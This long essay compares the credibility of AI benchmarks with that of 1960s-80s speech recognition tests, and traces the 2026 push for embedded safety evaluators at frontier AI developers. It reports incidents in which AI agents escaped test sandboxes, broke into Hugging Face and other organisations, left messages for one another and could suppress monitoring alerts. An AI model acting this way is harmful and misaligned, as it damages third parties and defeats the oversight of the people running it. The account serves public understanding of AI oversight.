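Buyers can also turn to independent comparisons, which sometimes give a different impression from the launch figures. TNW reports that when Astra came out, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor, but cost 75% more per task at full effort. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index, adding harder tasks and more private questions to prevent gaming. Buyers choosing a model that week would have had trouble knowing which score to use.

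Researchers had been warning about these problems for years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 works published from 2014 to 2024 that criticized benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The objections include poor documentation, answers leaking into training data, gaming, and tests that don't measure what their names suggest. Eriksson and colleagues looked for criticism by following citations from well-known critical papers, so their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often it does. The 2026 audits give error rates, but only for a few tests.

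### Spending and profits

Sceptics can judge the models by profits instead of benchmarks. If the models are as capable as their makers claim, the companies using them should be earning more, and technology companies are spending heavily on data centres because they expect this to happen. The consultancy McKinsey asks about this every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that the share of respondents at large organisations who were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

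The effect on profits did not grow with use. The Tribune's *AI adoption surges* reports that 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That share was essentially unchanged from the 39% in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025). Only 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant. ITPro adds that the people who manage AI still worry about its cost.

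This is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it has limits. The answers are respondents' estimates, and few companies can separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects their profits. The share of companies reporting some benefit could also stay flat while the benefit at each of them grows. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey closed on 8 June, before either GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra came out.

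The same survey makes it hard to argue that the tools don't work. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could now build it themselves with AI coding tools. Companies with the largest returns were about three times as likely to have redesigned how they work. The redesign may have led to the returns, or successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

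Unlike Pierce, most of McKinsey's respondents say the technology helps them but their employers have yet to profit from it. The survey gives reason to doubt promises of quick returns, which is different from doubting what the models can do.

### How fast the models improved

The evidence on the other side is how quickly models have mastered tests meant to be hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, once held the record on the original version of the benchmark with 13%. Astra scores 97.6% on the corrected version.

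| Test | Earlier best or OpenAI score | Later score | Time between | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | Eight months | About 30% of the problems are broken |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% | 97.6% | About a year | Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | About two months | Few: same games and harness |

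Models nearly solved Tier 4 14 months after Epoch introduced it in July 2025. They came close to the practical ceiling on SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after its release, helped by some leaked answers. ARC-AGI-3 lasted only six months if results from the more generous harness count, but models are still far from solving it on the standard one.

The faults in the tests can't explain most of this improvement. ARC Prize ran its own test on games it does not publish. Epoch's corrections may have raised FrontierMath scores by giving credit for right answers, but they affected fewer than half the Tier 4 problems, too few to explain a rise from 13% to 97.6%. OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't explain the rise either, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 83% without that access.

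Signs of progress also appear outside the tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, which would account for some of the rise. But they had no obvious reason to promote OpenAI's products, and few would credit a tool they had found useless.

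Models have also surprised the people who test them. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected even a model that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

The improvement is uneven, however. Astra solved two of the 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős, which shows how much harder open questions are than questions with known answers. Epoch ranks Astra below Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI, using roughly the standard a journal applies when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. They found it hard to decide whether some proofs met that standard. Like the readers who rated translations for Carroll in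 the 1960s, they were slow, but they could judge work that had no answer key.

### Distrust of the tests rather than the systems

Unlike the early speech recognisers, today's models were tested before they were distrusted. They have often done better than forecasters expected, and much of the distrust is directed at their scores. Some errors in those scores even made the models look worse than they were, a problem Pierce never worried about.

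Pierce's complaint that nobody could tell what a result meant applies to today's models. A coding score may reflect memorised answers, and a score on ARC-AGI-3 means little without knowing which harness the model used. But those who pay for the work show little sign of losing confidence in it. Customers are using AI more, and developers' revenue is growing. Doubts about published scores have not yet led to anything like the withdrawal of support that followed the ALPAC report or Pierce's letter.

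Today's developers also cannot answer the doubts as DARPA did, by introducing tests, because they already have tests, and another score from the same company would meet the same objections. Epoch and ARC Prize have responded with corrected answers, machine-checked proofs and clearly labelled test conditions. These make scores easier to interpret, but many of the figures in launch announcements still come from the company selling the model rather than from a neutral scorer like NIST.

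## What led to the demand for safety evaluations of frontier models?

NIST, which had scored DARPA's speech tests, took on a role in testing frontier models in November 2023, when the US government announced an AI Safety Institute there. The demand for testing came from concern about the models' capabilities rather than their shortcomings. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and it performed better than most people expected. Officials worried that its successors might help criminals or act without anyone's instructions.

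The announcement coincided with an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. The governments attending, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Britain also launched its own testing institute.

The leading developers were already writing rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold. They needed safety evaluations to determine whether a model had crossed one, and each company set the thresholds, ran the evaluations and interpreted the results itself.

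Only one of the five parts of the crisis-to-testing sequence was clearly present in 2023. Developers made large promises, though they mixed them with warnings. The models had not disappointed anyone who was paying for them. Investors were putting in more money, and neither the American nor the British government required a test before release.

Some researchers wanted development to stop in 2023. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that stopping then had made little sense, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and studying them would have revealed little about how a dangerous one might behave. If he is right, people began asking for safety tests several years before models were capable enough for the tests to reveal much.

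### Voluntary tests, 2023 to 2025

The first outside tests were informal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which examined GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre's warning that no one could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities until the centre had tested the final version and done further training on it. METR had tried out testing procedures with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing. But METR had no formal agreement with either company, and said that evaluators should have one.

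In August 2024 OpenAI promised the US institute early access to its next model. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also repeated a pledge to spend at least 20% of the company's computing power on safety. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, had said the company was not keeping the pledge. Like Pierce, Leike complained of a broken promise, but his complaint was about the company's conduct rather than how well its product worked.

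A company in a hurry can cut back on testing that nobody requires. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, based on a Financial Times report from April 2025, says that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model. GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, with automated tests and checks on nearly final versions. Automation may well have saved time, but nobody outside the company could tell how much.

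Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A rival has a strong reason to look for faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient if the other company is testing its models in return.

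Later that year METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risks from its own models. Anthropic gave the reviewers unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let them interview key employees. METR was checking a company's reasoning as well as its models months before the accidents of 2026. Legislators had also taken up the demand. Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* notes that California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety policies and follow them.

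By the end of 2025, outsiders distrusted some of what developers said about safety, and there was more testing than in 2023. But developers had lost nothing through this distrust that they needed testing to regain.

### Permission and accidents in 2026

Developers had their first setback in the early summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months in which the Trump administration held back new models with few rules and little explanation. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

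These were real withdrawals of permission, so the third part of the sequence had now occurred, but they came from fear of the models' abilities. Officials who thought OpenAI was exaggerating would have had no reason to delay its product.

The accidents became public in July. On the 16th, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. During the test, the models got out of an isolated environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

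OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

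Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, the models had internet access although their instructions said they did not. This defence is fair only up to a point, because in four of the six runs the attack continued after the model's written reasoning had identified the target as a real company.

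ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions by other companies after the Hugging Face case, including one about an intrusion into an Australian government website. It also links to a report that traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular. Outside testers such as Irregular can therefore contribute to accidents as well as help prevent them.

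On 26 August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account, reporting that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access and leaving messages for one another. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

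OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That figure is probably too high, because OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

These accidents gave people reason to doubt whether the companies could control the models, or would even notice when they had lost control. They did not make anyone doubt the models' abilities. The break-in was better evidence of capability than most benchmark scores, and OpenAI itself said it implied that hacking skills measured in the laboratory also worked in the real world.

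The accidents also showed that testing a model can itself do harm, because a developer has to turn some safeguards off to find out the worst the model can do. DARPA never had this problem in its contests, where a recogniser that failed only got some words wrong.

### Employees, evaluators and two chief executives

A week after OpenAI's admission, staff at the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it on his blog. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

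Nolan reports that the break-in seems to have alarmed people inside the companies, but it was not their only reason for signing. The letter is mainly about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic had already asked for a verifiable way to pause in June, before the accidents became public. Nolan's sources also say that no company can credibly slow down alone, because a less careful rival would overtake it. Each company would need somebody to verify that the others had slowed down too.

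In the 1960s, outsiders like Pierce doubted speech researchers' claims, whereas in the 2026 letter more than a thousand of the AI industry's own employees asked for help restraining it.

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. They could say a good deal about how the agents had worked together, but the warning signs appeared earlier, in May and June, so most of what is known about those signs comes from OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the three investigators spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was much worse than a human researcher's.

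On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of its own next generation since about that summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face case but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed embedded evaluators at every leading developer, then agreement on standards and speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

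Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did. The evaluators would have lasting access, much like an employee's, and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

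Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and evaluators published conditions for making such an arrangement credible. One of them was Arvind Narayanan, who had applied the term "credibility crisis" to Pierce's time. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that:

- developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find;
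- each developer should take in several evaluators with different expertise;
- evaluators should be free to publish, apart from limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board;
- developers should not be able to punish them for unwelcome findings, either in court or by cutting off their funding;
- evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work would see.

NIST met the first of these conditions, independence, in the 1980s without needing a written rule, because it was a government agency with no speech recogniser to sell. Today's evaluators have to negotiate their independence with the companies they inspect.

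### From finished models to the companies that train them

Until 2026, most safety testing took place shortly before a company released a model. Such testing would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also internal.

Testing the public product would also have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. The danger was greatest inside the company, where those protections were missing. The same is true of the employees' other worry, because a developer can use a model to help design its successor without releasing either.

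Embedded evaluators are meant to see AI companies' internal work. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. The first team of embedded evaluators started in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors.

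The team may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

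METR's staff look at a company's procedures and talk to its employees, whereas NIST only scored the output of speech recognisers. Michael Power's warning about audits therefore applies more strongly to METR's evaluations than to the speech tests, because a company could learn to keep good records for its evaluators while changing little about its real work. METR's access to internal tools and colleagues should make this harder, but that safeguard depends on six people keeping up with one of the busiest companies in the industry.

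In November, OpenAI signed its own agreements with four evaluators, on terms that many safety researchers thought much narrower than Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the pledge "just an awkward overpromise" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. He may hold a grudge, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the July attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

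### The old bargain

On one reading, the developers were doing what speech researchers had done in 1986. They had promised to keep dangerous models under control and published frameworks explaining how. In July Anthropic disclosed intrusions it had missed for months, and in August OpenAI admitted it had missed warnings for weeks. After that, there was little reason to trust a company's own assurance, so the two companies offered to let outsiders check. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Church similarly thought Wayne's tests had protected speech research against the charge of deceit.

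Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it offers deep access to a few outsiders, who report their conclusions to everyone else. DARPA's superiors were in a similar position to the public, because they could not judge the research themselves and relied on the scores.

But the companies' sponsors, their customers and investors, never left, and they were not waiting for METR's opinion before they spent more. Because so little support had gone, it is hard to find the fourth part of the sequence, in which support returns on condition of testing. Evaluation also predates the crisis, just as IBM's private tests predated Wayne's programme. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and in 2025 Anthropic had begun sorting its outside evaluators into levels of access. The accidents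 may still have persuaded Anthropic to go further and OpenAI to follow.

### Safety rules after an accident

The other reading is that dangerous products usually come under regulation this way. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a single federal agency for air safety. The collision did not make people doubt that aeroplanes could fly, and airlines did not need safety inspections to regain research grants.

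This explains why demand grew as the models became more capable, which would make little sense if testing were a remedy for disappointment. It also explains why customers stayed, just as people keep flying after a crash but expect someone to find the cause. In July METR outlined how outsiders could investigate AI agents that act against human intentions, and much of that work resembles crash investigation. Amodei and Anthropic take their precedent from banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

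The order of events is also a problem for this reading, because governments and developers started asking for safety tests in 2023, before any accident of this kind had happened. The accidents of 2026 did little damage by the standards of medicine or aviation, and Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case. Regulation also normally gives inspectors powers that a company can't refuse, whereas Anthropic invited METR in.

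Safety regulation better explains why people want frontier models tested, but the old bargain better explains why Anthropic and OpenAI offered to give evaluators access before any law required it.

### Who benefits from the demand

Sceptics see commercial motives behind the demand for safety evaluations. A large developer can afford inspections that might ruin a small competitor, and a limit on the speed of progress would protect whoever is already ahead. While his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, partly as "a positioning statement".

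The Next Web reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of doom. Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign the open-weight letter. It said it had never wanted to ban such models, but called for a crackdown on companies that train their own models on a rival's output on an industrial scale.

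Amodei doesn't deny that safety is good for business. In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He sees this as a way to make competition improve safety. By November he was also proposing laws that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

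Self-interest can't explain the whole demand. Many signatories of the evaluators' letter are academics with no developer to protect, and the employees' letter united people from rival companies. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run that summer, at what it called significant cost. But companies that sincerely want safety rules may prefer the ones that suit them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

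The Trump administration has resisted making limits compulsory. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the White House accord that he and several developers signed that month is voluntary. People who oppose a slowdown have long argued that it would give China the lead, and in their letter the employees try to meet this objection by asking for an international effort. Yet a few months earlier, the administration had delayed two companies' models. Developers had learned that they could lose permission to release a model, but no general rule specified which test they had to pass to regain it.

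## What can be withheld from a developer that fails or refuses a test?

In 1986 DARPA could set the test, have NIST score it and decide who received the next grant. Each grant ran out, and researchers had to persuade the agency to give them another, so DARPA could stop funding a speech recogniser without proving that it was bad.

Even then, funding did not always follow test scores. ARPA let speech funding lapse in 1976 after Harpy met its target, and Carnegie Mellon lost the 1987 contest but returned the next year. DARPA also could not control companies that paid for their own research. IBM had funded its own speech work since 1972, and DARPA could not have closed that laboratory however badly its systems scored. Today's leading AI developers are more like IBM than Carnegie Mellon in this respect.

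### Who pays for frontier AI

Most of the money comes from customers and investors, and the reported sums are large but uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Less than seven weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion. OpenAI may have grown that fast, or the two reports may have measured different things. Reuters cited one source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. All these figures project recent sales over a full year, so they are not what either company earned in the past twelve months.

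Figures for capital spending are firmer, because companies announce their plans to shareholders. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its own plan to about $220 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but the total is far larger than the $15 million that ARPA's entire speech programme cost in the 1970s.

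Developers also carry out most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. This count would miss outside work that developers chose not to cite.

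*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need. This lets developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. DARPA and NIST, by contrast, controlled nearly all of these things in the speech tests.

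### Fines and market access

The European Union comes closest to having a penalty for refusing a test. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's turnover were $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

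The EU's rules on outside testing are vaguer. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which requires signatories to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. A developer could therefore offer evaluators very little and deny that it had refused anything.

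Keeping a model off the market is also a poor response to an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. DARPA had power over work inside the laboratory because it was paying for the research. A regulator that controls only sales has leverage only if the developer wants to sell something later.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI would take in that much within eight minutes if Axios is right about its revenue. The law does not require a model to pass an outside test, and it gives the state no power to block a release.

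*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence. AI changes so fast, it argues, that a strict rule could be useless by the time it applied, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies a way to check it. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, and a third works for Transluce, an evaluator that would gain from a larger market for checking. But the paper doesn't claim that the law is sufficient, and it calls for California to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation.

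New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary Mondaq published in April.

Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues. But the developer hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so a company could probably pass by following an undemanding framework it wrote itself.

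Inspectors in older industries have much more power. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list American laws that give officials access to nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. A slaughterhouse covered by the federal law can't sell meat that inspectors have not passed, so it loses its market if it refuses them. No American law treats frontier models this way, though the delays of early summer 2026 showed that Washington can withhold permission.

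### The White House Accord and the California lawsuit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no penalties. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

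The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, it said that they "also support" its commitments under the accord. The word "also" implies that the agreements had another purpose, and Altman had promised to admit evaluators two weeks before anyone signed the accord. ITPro therefore read too much into the announcement when it took it as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act.

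On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the agreements, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He calls the break-in "one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit can't be why OpenAI let the evaluators in, since at least one of them had announced its agreement three days earlier.

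*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to monitor its models better, test them in secure environments, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, but a different count could make them much larger. The other remedies matter more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta also asks a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would bind the company, which an evaluator's report cannot do. But the case has only begun, and OpenAI has not yet lost anything.

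The suit also suggests how a voluntary promise could become enforceable. Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company that ignores a public commitment it made could be liable for misleading people, even though the commitment itself had no legal force. That might lead developers to keep their promises or to promise less.

Disclosure could become riskier too. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to host evaluators who could uncover legally damaging facts. Withholding information is also risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency" as well.

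The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit in which Florida names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. These suits could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, but they concern a product that people were already using, and a court can punish a company for harm without considering whether the company passed a safety test.

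### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers could stop paying, as a dissatisfied sponsor does. They had a reason to do so after July 2026, but both reports of OpenAI's rising revenue came after the company had admitted responsibility for the break-in. The figures are unreliable, though they would have to be badly wrong to hide a boycott. Investors seemed no more worried. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI might not get that much, but it would hardly have sought it if it expected investors to flee.

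One reason may be that customers do not bear most of the risk. Someone who pays for a coding assistant loses nothing when an experimental agent from the same developer breaks into another company's servers. DARPA, by contrast, was paying for recognisers that the Defense Department might use, so the department itself would have borne the consequences of a bad one.

A large buyer could still make testing a condition of purchase, as the US government did with computers in the 1970s. The government could require an outside safety evaluation before its agencies bought a model, but a developer that refused would lose only government sales.

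Insurers have a better reason to care, because they may have to pay the victims. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer until an outsider had inspected its safeguards, or charge more if the inspection went badly. Some companies already sell AI insurance, and Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded one, signed the evaluators' open letter in September. But insurers can put pressure only on companies that need cover. A developer with tens of billions of dollars could pay most claims itself, so insurers would probably have more influence over the smaller businesses that use its models.

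### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI had no legal duty to sign the agreements of 16 November, and it decided what to offer. It chose three nonprofit or specialist research groups that study dangerous behaviour in models, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
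| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' unedited written reasoning, some of OpenAI's tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each team member and will decide whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how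 much the refusals mattered.

Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". That could cover most of what an embedded evaluator sees. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the unredacted report. The public won't learn what Transluce finds in any internal-only model, even though an internal prototype caused the accident that made this access seem urgent.

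Apollo has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

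Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. To publish an engineer's claim that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and it might need OpenAI's permission to see the logs.

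In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee worried about retaliation from making contact.

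Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives it a reason to be unfriendly, but the published terms support this criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and calls the four evaluators a good choice, but objects that none of them will do the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

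OpenAI answered that the evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who manages this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said its rules balance access, security and the independence of the assessments. Some limits are reasonable, because the more an evaluator can see, the more it can leak. But wider access was possible, since Anthropic had already given it to METR.

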